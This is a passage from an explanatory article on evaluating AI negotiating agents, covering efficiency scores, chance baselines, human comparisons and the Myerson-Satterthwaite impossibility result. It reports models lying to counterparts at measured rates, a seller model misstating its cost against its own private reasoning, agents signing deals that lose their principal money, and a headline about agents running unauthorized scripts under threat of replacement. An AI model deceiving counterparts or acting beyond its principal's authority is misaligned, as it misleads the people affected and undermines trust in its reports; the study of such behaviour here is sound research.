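1. Write a private payoff table for each agent. A sees the buyer's column of figures and B sees the supplier's. Each also learns what its principal gets without a deal.
2. List every possible deal, in this case the eight packages.
3. Work out both payoffs for each package, then find the Pareto frontier and the largest joint surplus, which is 140.
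4. Let the agents exchange messages and offers until one accepts or they run out of turns. Each offer usually comes in a fixed format alongside the message, so that a program can read it.
5. Look up the result. If the agents agree on fast delivery and a long term, the list gives (70, 50), an efficiency score of 86%, and a missed compatible issue.

Nobody has to judge whether the conversation sounded cooperative.

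*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five issues with five options each, which makes 3,125 possible packages, few enough for a computer to list. Each side had 100 points spread over the issues and a walk-away value of 30. Every scenario had two issues that the sides weighted differently, one on which they wanted opposite things equally strongly, one on which they wanted the same thing, and one minor issue. The researchers therefore knew in advance which mistakes were possible and could count how often agents made each one.

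They wrote 40 scenarios, some about a job offer and some about a supply contract. Models from two families played each scenario in both role assignments under each of two instructions, for a total of 160 negotiations. One instruction told the models to describe their priorities truthfully, and the other allowed them to mislead.

### Chance as a floor

Because random choices in the computing contract already average a joint surplus of 90, or 64% of the maximum, it is more informative to measure how far a deal gets from chance to the best available:

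(joint surplus − chance average) / (maximum − chance average)

For fast delivery with a long term, this is (120 − 90)/(140 − 90), or 60%. Psychologists use the same correction when they measure how often two raters agree, because raters who guess will sometimes agree.

| Package | Joint surplus | Efficiency score | Distance covered from chance to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contract | 40 | 29% | −100% |
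| Northern site | 60 | 43% | −60% |
| Fast delivery alone, or long term alone | 80 | 57% | −20% |
| Northern site with either fast delivery or long term | 100 | 71% | 20% |
| Fast delivery and long term | 120 | 86% | 60% |
| All three | 140 | 100% | 100% |

The corrected score is also the same whether or not researchers subtract the walk-away values from total utility. Some don't, which makes every deal look better. If walking away were worth 100 to each firm, fast delivery with a long term would have a total utility of 320 out of a possible 340, or 94%. The chance average would also rise, to 290, so the corrected score would still be (320 − 290)/(340 − 290), or 60%.

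The Pareto test also needs a baseline for random choice. Three of the eight packages are efficient, so a package chosen at random passes 37.5% of the time and includes the northern site half the time.

Evaluators have to decide which packages a random baseline includes. Li and colleagues averaged over the packages that both sides would accept. This sets a fairly high baseline, because two agents choosing at random from all packages would sometimes pick one that one of them should refuse. It suits comparisons among signed deals, but it gives the agents no credit for staying inside the zone of possible agreement.

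Even so, Li and colleagues found that the agents barely beat it. The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average and with no formatting failures, but the deals were poor.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

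The agents' deals lost 3.7 percentage points less of the available value than the average acceptable package in the same scenario. That difference is too large to be luck, but it is only about 15% of the gap between chance and the best deal. The raw figure, 79.5% of the available value, makes the agents look much better than this comparison does.

The frontier result tells us less than it seems to. With 154 signed deals, 0.7% is one deal and chance would have produced about two. The test is also harsh with 3,125 packages, because one wrong step on a minor issue is enough to fail it. The compatible issue is more worrying, because the agents chose the shared favourite no more often than a random draw would have. (A deal one step away from it also counted as a miss, so some of these misses were small.)

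Deception doesn't explain much of the loss. Agents told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value, and those allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a gap small enough to be noise.

### How agents misread the other side

To find out why agents missed shared interests, Li and colleagues asked a model 2,880 sets of questions about fixed transcripts, changing one detail at a time. When the model read from a negotiator's position, it correctly named the counterpart's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. It identified the compatible issue as compatible 36.9% of the time.

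It also misjudged the counterpart's walk-away value by 22.9 points on average, almost always by guessing too high. The direction can be inferred from what happened when the researchers described the counterpart as senior: the model's estimates rose by 1.10 points and its average error rose by 1.09, which is possible only if nearly all the estimates were already too high. Since the true value was 30, the typical estimate must have been around 53. An agent that makes this mistake will rule out many deals its counterpart would accept.

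The researchers then gave the transcripts to an outside reader with its own stake in such deals, and changed only that reader's payoff table. The reader correctly named the counterpart's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the counterpart's, and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. The 15-point gap therefore came from the reader's own preferences. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone made a difference of 5.3 points, and describing the counterpart as senior or junior made no difference.

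Li and colleagues call this projection, but it isn't necessarily irrational. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that when you know little about a stranger, your own preferences are reasonable evidence about theirs. A model reading an ambiguous transcript may be doing something similar. In these scenarios, though, the two sides always had different top priorities, so a negotiator who projected its own onto the counterpart was bound to be wrong. If a benchmark gives both sides similar preferences, a model that only projects will appear to understand its counterpart.

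Li and colleagues also asked what the counterpart believed about the negotiator's priorities. The answers matched the counterpart's stated belief 72.5% of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. That may be right, but the same model answered for both sides, and we would expect it to agree with itself fairly often when it reads the same transcript twice.

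Deals were only slightly better when the model understood its counterpart better. In the half of the negotiations where the model read the counterpart more accurately, the agents lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They settled on the shared favourite in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% in the other half. This fits the earlier finding that models can describe a counterpart's preferences accurately and still fail to use them when trading.

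### People as a yardstick

A chance baseline shows whether agents did better than picking deals at random. Someone deciding whether to replace a human negotiator also needs to know how well people do on the same task.

Zhu and colleagues gave 13 models the job-offer case. In an earlier test of the same case, 23 pairs of MBA students had averaged 0.874 of the maximum joint surplus. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 20 times. The models played both unaided and with *scaffolding*, software around a model that structures its work. One part of the scaffolding kept a running record of the counterpart's apparent preferences, and another planned each round.

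| Model | Efficiency alone | Efficiency with scaffolding | Verified deals out of 20 (alone, scaffolded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19, 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20, 18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 18, 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19, 18 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 0.938 | 16, 15 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19, 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | 18, 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.860 | 19, 17 |
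| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 16, 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18, 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19, 20 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.780 | 0.860 | 19, 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20, 12 |

Without scaffolding, the top three models did significantly better than the students and the bottom six did significantly worse. With it, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse. Scaffolding significantly raised the scores of six models, by 8 to 11 points, but did little for models already near the top.

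These averages cover only the runs that ended in a verified deal, which affects some comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to improve from 0.754 to 0.860, but its verified deals fell from 20 to 12. If we count the missing runs as zero, its average instead falls from 0.75 to 0.52. By this measure, Grok 3 also gets worse, from 0.81 to 0.72, GPT-4.1 stays about the same, and Claude Opus 4.5 still improves, from 0.76 to 0.90. Zero may be too harsh, since a run could fail verification because of a badly formatted answer rather than a breakdown in talks, though either failure would leave a firm without a valid contract.

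A chance floor would also change how large the gaps look. Suppose a random package in this case captured 64% of the maximum, as it did in the computing contract. The students would then have covered 65% of the distance from chance to the best deal, GPT-5 89%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on its own, 31%.

AI negotiators can also be compared with a program built for the task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom Bayesian agents (programs that revise their estimates by the rules of probability) in the same trading games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive offers. The people and the language models ended up with similar totals, so a negotiator can match human performance and still gain much less than it could have.

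### Where the lost value goes

A single efficiency score doesn't show whether agents failed to agree or agreed on bad terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, distinguished these two failures in a simulated supply chain. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The buyer and seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment.

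The payment only moves money between the two sides, so the joint surplus depends only on the quantity. An unsold unit wastes $30 and a missed sale forgoes $30, so if demand follows a normal curve, the best quantity is the average demand, 80 or 40.

In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Liang and Xu divided the missing 4.56 percentage points into three parts.

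| Source of the loss | Percentage points | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor terms in deals that neither side should have refused | 2.89 | 63% |
| No deal | 1.11 | 24% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 0.56 | 12% |

The last row makes the money-losing deals look less serious than they were. They made up over 6% of the negotiations, far more than the 1% that ended without a deal. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The seller gained what the buyer lost, so the error barely affected the joint surplus. It would matter a great deal to a company whose agent signed such a contract, which is a good reason to report separately the share of deals that leave a party below its walk-away value.

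These errors were concentrated in the weakest models. GPT-4o-mini was involved in a money-losing deal in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering). The three strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never made such a deal when negotiating with copies of themselves.

The 95.4% figure also needs a baseline. With normally distributed demand, agents that ignored the buyer's private information and always settled on 60 units, halfway between the two best quantities, would capture about 73% of the maximum on average (83% when demand was high and 62% when it was low). Liang and Xu's agents closed roughly five-sixths of the gap between that baseline and the maximum. This is still a strong result, and much better than what Li and colleagues found.

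### Scores that combine several goals

Evaluators often want one number that also reflects speed or fairness. Liang and Xu calculated a second efficiency score that discounts the gains with each round of talks. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical solution, so the discount lowered their score from 95.4% to 66.2%. It also changed the ranking. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 98.7% before the discount, but Qwen3-Max fell to 50.8% and the faster Gemini model to 79.3%. Liang and Xu present the discount as a stress test, not an estimate of how much delay actually reduces the gains, which seems right because a round between two AI agents takes seconds.

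AgenticPay, the set of simulated markets built by Liu and colleagues, combines agreement, joint surplus, fairness and speed. If r_A and r_B are the two parties' surpluses divided by the largest joint surplus available, a valid deal in round t scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_A × r_B)

Every valid deal earns 20 points. The other 80 depend on the product of the two parties' surpluses, which Nash's solution also uses. A deal earns all 80 only if the parties create the largest possible total surplus and split it equally. The computing contract would score as follows if the agents agreed in the first round.

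| Package | Surplus (A, B) | Efficiency score | AgenticPay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (80, 60) | 100% | 98 |
| Fast delivery and long term | (70, 50) | 86% | 77 |
| Long term and northern site | (20, 80) | 71% | 46 |
| Fast delivery and northern site | (90, 10) | 71% | 35 |
| Northern site | (30, 30) | 43% | 35 |
| Fast delivery | (80, 0) | 57% | 20 |

The deals (90, 10) and (30, 30) both score 35. In the first, the agents have found an efficient package but split the gains unevenly, while in the second they have split the gains evenly but missed most of them. A developer who saw only the score wouldn't know which problem to fix.

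The scores are also easy to misread, because they can be much lower than the share of the available value that a model's deals capture. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average, 42.3 out of 100, but its deals captured 67% of the available value. The formula multiplies the two surpluses, so even an equal split of 67% would score only about 56, and uneven splits, delays and failed talks lower the average further.

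| Model | AgenticPay score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 |

Liu and colleagues also report the components of the combined score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of its deals, more often than any other model. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%, yet its combined score is slightly higher. When Liu and colleagues counted only deals that were also reasonably even, the two models were almost level, at 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of Claude's efficient deals were therefore lopsided, which the combined score alone does not show.

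There is a fair case for including the split, because the parties in AgenticPay can shift money through the price, and the main bargaining solutions then all recommend equal gains. But the researchers chose the weights of 20 and 80, and different weights could rank the models differently. A combined score is most useful as a summary presented above the separate figures.

### Why the results differ

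The experiments give very different impressions of how well AI agents create value.

| Study | What the agents negotiated | Who played whom | Share of joint value captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five issues with five options each | Two model families | 79.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A job offer | Copies of one model | 75% to 96%, depending on the model |
| Liang and Xu | A quantity and a payment | Copies of one model | 95.4% |
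| Liu and colleagues | A price and several other terms | The same model in every role | 57% to 67%, depending on the model |

Much of the difference comes from the scenarios. In the supply chain, only the quantity affects the total, and the buyer's agent has all the information it needs to calculate the best one. In *Mind or Message?*, neither side can find the best package without learning what the other wants. AgenticPay also makes splitting the difference much more harmful than it would be in many negotiations, because the largest joint surplus for each term on a continuous scale, such as the length of a lease, always lies at one end of the range. If the ideal lease is 24 months and the shortest on offer is 12, agents who agree on 18 lose half of what that term could have added.

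Scaffolding also affects scores. Liu and colleagues had their agents write down an estimate of the counterpart's position before each message. Without this step, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in two-party talks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in markets with several buyers or sellers. As in PieArena, a weaker model benefited from a reminder to think about the other side.

Results from copies of one model may not carry over to mixed pairs. Two copies of Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus, but pairs in which it was the seller captured only 91.9% with GPT-5.2 and 94.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Mixed pairs in which it was the buyer stayed above 98%. A company that tested Qwen3-Max only against itself would have missed this weakness, even though the company's suppliers and customers would probably use other models. Some researchers therefore study mixed populations. Smithline, Mascioli and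 colleagues do so in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, as do the organisers of a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations that MIT Sloan describes.

Rankings from mixed pairs often measure how much value a model claims rather than how much it creates. Zhu and colleagues ranked models by the share of the gains each one took from its opponents. Claude Opus 4.5 without scaffolding came first in the cases with several issues, although pairs of Opus 4.5 agents had created significantly less value than the students. Against people, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains when only the price was at stake. In a job negotiation against students who had just had extra coaching, it took 46.2%, close enough to an even split that the difference could be chance.

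Across PieArena's mixed pairs, the lie rate was 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.6% for GPT-5 and 16.1% for Grok 3. The rate also depended on the type of case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3% in cases with several issues to 50.4% when only the price was at stake, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies more on claims that the other side can't check, such as a rival quote. Scaffolding had no consistent effect. With it, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. In the cases with several issues, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share of the gains. An efficiency score for a price negotiation wouldn't show any of this, because every agreement inside the zone gets 100%.

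Newer models have replaced many of those tested. Liang and Xu used GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. PieArena, the supply-chain study and AgenticPay included no latest-generation models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By November 2026, researchers were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), and TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes tests of GPT-6.1-Sol. Li and colleagues do not name their two model families, so it is hard to tell how dated their results are.

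Newer models may well do better. In the supply-chain study, the strongest tier of models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest captured 91.0%. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored far below the older GPT-5 in the job-offer case, so progress isn't uniform. The individual scores will become outdated sooner than the methods and the lessons about floors, missing runs and mixed pairs.

More results may be on the way. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on December 5, 2026, that Yale University had highlighted an analysis of negotiations among five leading AI models. The announcement promises some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead, but doesn't name the models or the winner. PieArena also has several authors at Yale, but it covers 13 models and more than 25,000 transcripts, and nothing in the announcement connects the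 two. Knowing the winner would help someone choose an agent to bargain for them, but to judge whether the deals were good for both sides, we would also need the joint surplus, the best available deal in each case, and what a random acceptable package would have achieved.

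## What private information makes impossible

An efficiency score of 100% means that two agents did as well as someone who could read both sides' payoff tables. The agents can't read each other's tables, and each has a reason to misrepresent its own. Even perfectly skilled agents would therefore miss some mutually beneficial deals, and a fair measure has to allow for that.

### Why shading pays

Suppose the two firms in the computing contract can pay each other, and they submit their figures to a program. The program picks the package with the largest reported total and sets a payment that equalises the reported gains. If both firms report honestly, they make all three changes and gain 70 each.

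Fast delivery is worth 60 to the buyer. If the buyer reports 40, the program still picks all three changes, but it calculates a gain of 60 for each side and sets no payment, so the buyer actually gains 80. Each dollar of understatement earns the buyer 50 cents, as long as its report stays above the supplier's cost of 20. The supplier can likewise raise its gain from 70 to 82.5 by claiming that fast delivery costs it 45, if the buyer reports honestly. But if both firms misreport this way, the reported cost of 45 exceeds the reported value of 40, so the program drops fast delivery and each firm gains 50 instead of 70.

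Language models can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-5.1 could pay up to 26.6 for an item that cost the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, 22.4. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller noted in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its own reasoning, the buyer treated this claim as evidence of a higher cost. The seller refused 26 as well, and both sides got nothing.

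### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules of bargaining can fully prevent such losses. In their model, one seller owns one indivisible item and one buyer may want it. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent random numbers. Each comes from a continuous range in which any value is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Each party knows its own number but only the distribution of the other's, and neither minds risk. A procedure should ideally have four properties:

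- **Efficiency:** the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never otherwise.
- **Incentive compatibility:** each party does best by reporting honestly if it expects the other to do so.
- **Voluntary participation:** a party that knows its own number, but not the other's, never expects to lose by taking part.
- **Budget balance:** the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

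Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has all four.

The theorem applies only when the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and both sides have private information. If costs ran from 0 to 40 and values from 50 to 90, both sides would always gain by trading at a fixed price of 45. If everyone knew the seller's cost, the buyer could offer exactly that amount whenever it valued the item more. In the supply chain that Liang and Xu simulated, only the buyer had private information, so the theorem doesn't explain the 4.6% of the surplus that their agents lost.

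The proof considers only procedures in which both parties report their true numbers, but the revelation principle extends its result to negotiations where people bluff. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we could build a machine that takes both parties' reported numbers, works out how each would have bluffed in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. Neither party would gain by lying to the machine, because it already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. So if no honest procedure is efficient, no equilibrium of any bargaining game is efficient either.

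The rest of the proof adds up the gains that buyers and sellers must receive to be honest. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0.51 can pretend that its value is 0.50. It would then trade as often and on the same terms as a buyer whose value is 0.50, but gain 0.01 more from each trade. To keep it honest, the procedure must let it gain at least as much by telling the truth. A buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of trading.

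Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, because that is the chance that the seller's cost is lower. Adding up these probabilities from 0 to v gives v²/2, the expected gain the buyer needs to report honestly, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers also need an average of 1/6, for a total of 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average. Either somebody would have to take part at an expected loss, or an outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6.

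For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral over t of (1 − F_B(t)) × F_S(t), where F_B(t) and F_S(t) are the chances that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are below t. The shortfall is positive whenever the range of buyer values overlaps the range of seller costs.

### The 84% ceiling

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the largest expected gain that any procedure can achieve in the evenly spread case. To achieve it, the item must change hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The gap g between value and cost has density 1 − g, so the expected gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

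| Procedure | Share of worthwhile trades made | Expected joint gain | Share of full-information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure with private information | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |

The best procedure misses almost half of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of their total value, because it misses the least valuable ones.

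A simple game reaches this ceiling. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v writes 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c writes 2c/3 + 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.3, they write 0.62 and 0.45 and trade at 0.53. If the seller's cost is 0.6 instead, the seller writes 0.65 and they miss a trade that would have created a total gain of 0.2.

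So strategic agents who can't check each other's claims shouldn't be measured against 100% of the full-information gain. In this case, a pair that captured 80% of that gain would have achieved 95% of what was possible. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares its players with a full-information maximum that the researchers consider unlikely to be reachable. In its three-chip game, people captured 59% of that maximum and language models up to 62%, while the custom Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% across the versions of the game. Finding the highest reachable share was too complex, so we can't tell how much of the Bayesian agents' shortfall came from how they bargained.

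The 84% applies only to evenly spread values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the full-information gain when the two values are independent, and that in some cases it can do no better than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%. At the other extreme, Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with no loss. The seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. An evaluator therefore needs to calculate the ceiling for each benchmark from its payoff distribution.

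This is harder when a deal covers several issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two assets, such as patents. If one party owns both assets and they are worth more together, efficiency requires selling both or neither, and full efficiency is again impossible. If they are worth less together than separately, full efficiency can be possible, partly because the owner may be better off without one of them, for instance when each patent carries fees. If each party starts with one asset, full efficiency can instead be possible only when the assets are worth more together.

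Linking many decisions can also reduce the loss. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that if two parties face many independent decisions, a procedure can limit how often each claims that an issue is vital. A party that may call only a tenth of the issues vital has little reason to use that label on a minor one. Two firms whose agents make hundreds of similar deals could use such a rule, but it wouldn't help with a single contract.

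### Before, during and after

Whether a procedure is efficient also depends on when we judge the parties' welfare. We can judge it before any party knows its own value, when each knows only its own, or when everyone knows all the values. At each stage, we can either account for the incentive to misreport or ignore it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares the six resulting concepts of efficiency.

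Before they learn their values, both parties prefer the midpoint game to a fixed price of 1/2, because it gives each an average of 0.070 instead of 0.063. Once each knows its own value, neither has a reason to prefer the fixed price. A buyer with a value v above 1/2 expects (v − 1/4)²/2 from the midpoint game, which is never less than the (v − 1/2)/2 it expects from the fixed price. But if the value turns out to be 0.55 and the cost 0.45, the parties would have traded at the fixed price but not in the midpoint game.

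Benchmarks usually evaluate deals after the fact and ignore incentives, which is the most demanding combination of standards. A single missed trade is therefore weak evidence of bad bargaining, because even two agents following the best available procedure would miss some trades.

Agreeing on a procedure early can remove the loss. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed one that is efficient, gives both sides reason to be honest and balances its budget. However, some parties expect to lose from it once they know their own values. If values are evenly spread and the cost of inducing honesty is split equally, each side expects to gain 0.083 before learning its value, more than in the midpoint game. A buyer who then learned that its value was below 0.41 would want to leave, so the procedure works only if the parties bind themselves before they know their values. *Efficient and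 Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how the timing of such commitments limits what contracts can achieve. Companies could sign a framework agreement before any particular order, but an AI agent usually starts bargaining after its principal has decided what it wants.

The parties also need to stick to the procedure. Holmstrom and Myerson show that everyone may vote to replace a rule even if it is efficient given the incentives. They call rules that resist such votes durable. The midpoint game raises a similar problem. If the buyer writes 0.62 and the seller writes 0.65, there is no trade, and both would like another try. But if they expect a second try, each has more reason to shade their first offer.

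### Which conditions could AI agents escape?

AI agents differ from people in ways that might break one of the theorem's assumptions. Developers can train them, inspect them and connect them to software that enforces promises. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) is sceptical, arguing that new trading technology has only ever changed which desirable property a market gives up. She lists truthfulness among the properties a design can give up. But giving up truthfulness doesn't avoid the impossibility when agents are strategic, because the revelation principle extends the theorem to games in which everyone bluffs.

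If developers could train both agents to report their true values, the agents would make every worthwhile trade. But an honest agent does badly against a strategic one. The table gives average gains in the midpoint game when costs and values are spread evenly between $0 and $100.

| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Honest buyer, strategic seller | $3.70 | $11.11 | $14.81 |
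| Both strategic | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

Both sides would gain if everyone followed a norm of honesty, but each developer would gain more by breaking it. If one company alone deployed an honest buyer, it would lose about half of its gains to strategic sellers.

A ban on lying wouldn't be enough either. An agent can offer $62 for something worth $80 to its principal without making any false statement. To avoid the loss, it would also have to volunteer its limit, which few principals would want, and there is some evidence that they would be right. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 price negotiations among five models with hidden limits. Where a worthwhile deal existed, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, kept the smallest share of the gains (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%).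 OpenAI's o3 conceded most slowly as a buyer, kept 47.2% and closed 98.0%. Conceding quickly isn't the same as disclosing a limit, and five models are too few to prove a cause, but the result is evidence against the idea that an accommodating agent will at least close more deals.

**Verifiable disclosure** could let an agent prove its claims, for example by showing a supplier's quote or letting the other side inspect its code. Disclosure could also be conditional, so that neither side reveals anything unless the other does. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proved that programs that can disclose information this way can reach fully efficient outcomes under certain conditions.

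The most important facts are hard to prove. A principal can give its agent a false limit, and the agent can then truthfully prove that this was its instruction. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that when sellers promise not to exploit what they can predict about a buyer, evidence can distinguish real restraint from empty assurances only within a clearly defined boundary. Disclosure also creates the negotiator's dilemma, because if a buyer proves it would pay $80, the seller may then demand $79.

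**A trusted mediator** is a neutral program that both agents report to in confidence and that never reveals what it learns. The theorem already covers this case, because the machine in its proof is such a mediator. The agents still have an incentive to shade their reports, because the reports affect the price. A mediator can help agents that would otherwise make mistakes, but it can't get strategic agents past the 84% ceiling unless it can also check their claims or add money.

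A for-profit mediator makes things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls the only route to a trade earns most by allowing it only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, the broker charges the buyer 0.7, pays the seller 0.4 and keeps 0.3. On average, joint gains fall to half of the full-information level, and the broker takes half of what is left. Companies that run marketplaces for AI agents may have the same incentive.

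An outsider could subsidise the trade by charging the buyer only the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's full reported value. Neither party's report would then affect its own price, so both could safely be honest. The outsider would pay the difference, which averages 1/6, or $16.67 per pair, as much as all the gains from trade. This would raise the pair's joint gains by $2.60 over the best unsubsidised procedure. The agents could also collude. If the buyer reported $100 and the seller $0, the buyer would pay nothing and the seller would collect $100.

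Large markets can solve this problem with less loss. Aldridge describes a method, proposed by Preston McAfee in 1992, that cancels the least valuable trade if necessary and uses the excluded bids to set prices for the rest. The loss is tiny with a thousand pairs, but with one buyer and one seller, any cancelled trade is the only trade.

### How much should each agent know?

If private information causes the loss, telling agents more about each other should help. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, four from OpenAI and two each from Google, Anthropic and xAI. Copies of the same model negotiated in three settings. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own gains and varied only what it knew about the others.

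| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap two kinds of resource | Own values | Which resource the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| One buyer and one seller agree on a price | Own value or cost | Whether a profitable price exists | The other's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices | Own value or cost | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | Everyone's exact values and costs |

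The researchers scored each negotiation in two ways. *Candidate quality* is the score of the best offer anyone made that would have left neither side worse off. *Realised performance* is the score of the final outcome. The difference between them, the *realisation gap*, is the value that the agents found in an offer but didn't secure in the final outcome. In the auctions, candidate quality is instead the gain that would have resulted if every profitable pair formed by the submitted prices had traded.

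For resource swaps and auctions, the score is joint gains as a percentage of the maximum. For haggling over a price, where every deal creates the same total, the researchers used a normalised version of the product in Nash's solution:

4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

The price setting closely matches Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, because the researchers told the agents that values and costs were spread evenly from 20 to 100. On this 80-point range, the minimum gap of 1/4 becomes 20. The gap was 15 or less in a third of the negotiations, so agents who knew only their own numbers and followed the best procedure would have failed to reach a deal in all of them. A low score in the least-informed condition therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agents bargained poorly.

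Moving from coarse to full information had very different effects on different models.

| Model | Swaps (% of maximum) | Auctions (% of maximum) | Price haggling (Nash score, six messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 → 90.8 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 → 79.0 | Fell | Rose |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 → 88.4 | 98.9 → 91.0 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 → 85.6 | 93.6 → 92.0 | Rose |
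| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | 94.6 → 64.1 | Rose |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 97.4 → 62.1 | 0.71 → 0.17 |

One of the swap markets helps explain the losses. Suppose A has three spare units of X, which it values at 5 each, and B has three spare units of Y, which A values at 95 each. B values X at 55 and Y at 45. If they swap all three units, A gains 270 and B gains 30. B could instead offer only one Y for all three X. B would then gain 120 and A would still gain 80, but the total would fall from 300 to 200. Erdogan and colleagues call this an *extractive counteroffer*, meaning one that raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total compared with the previous offer. B can be sure A would accept if it knows A's exact values, but not if it knows only that A prefers Y.

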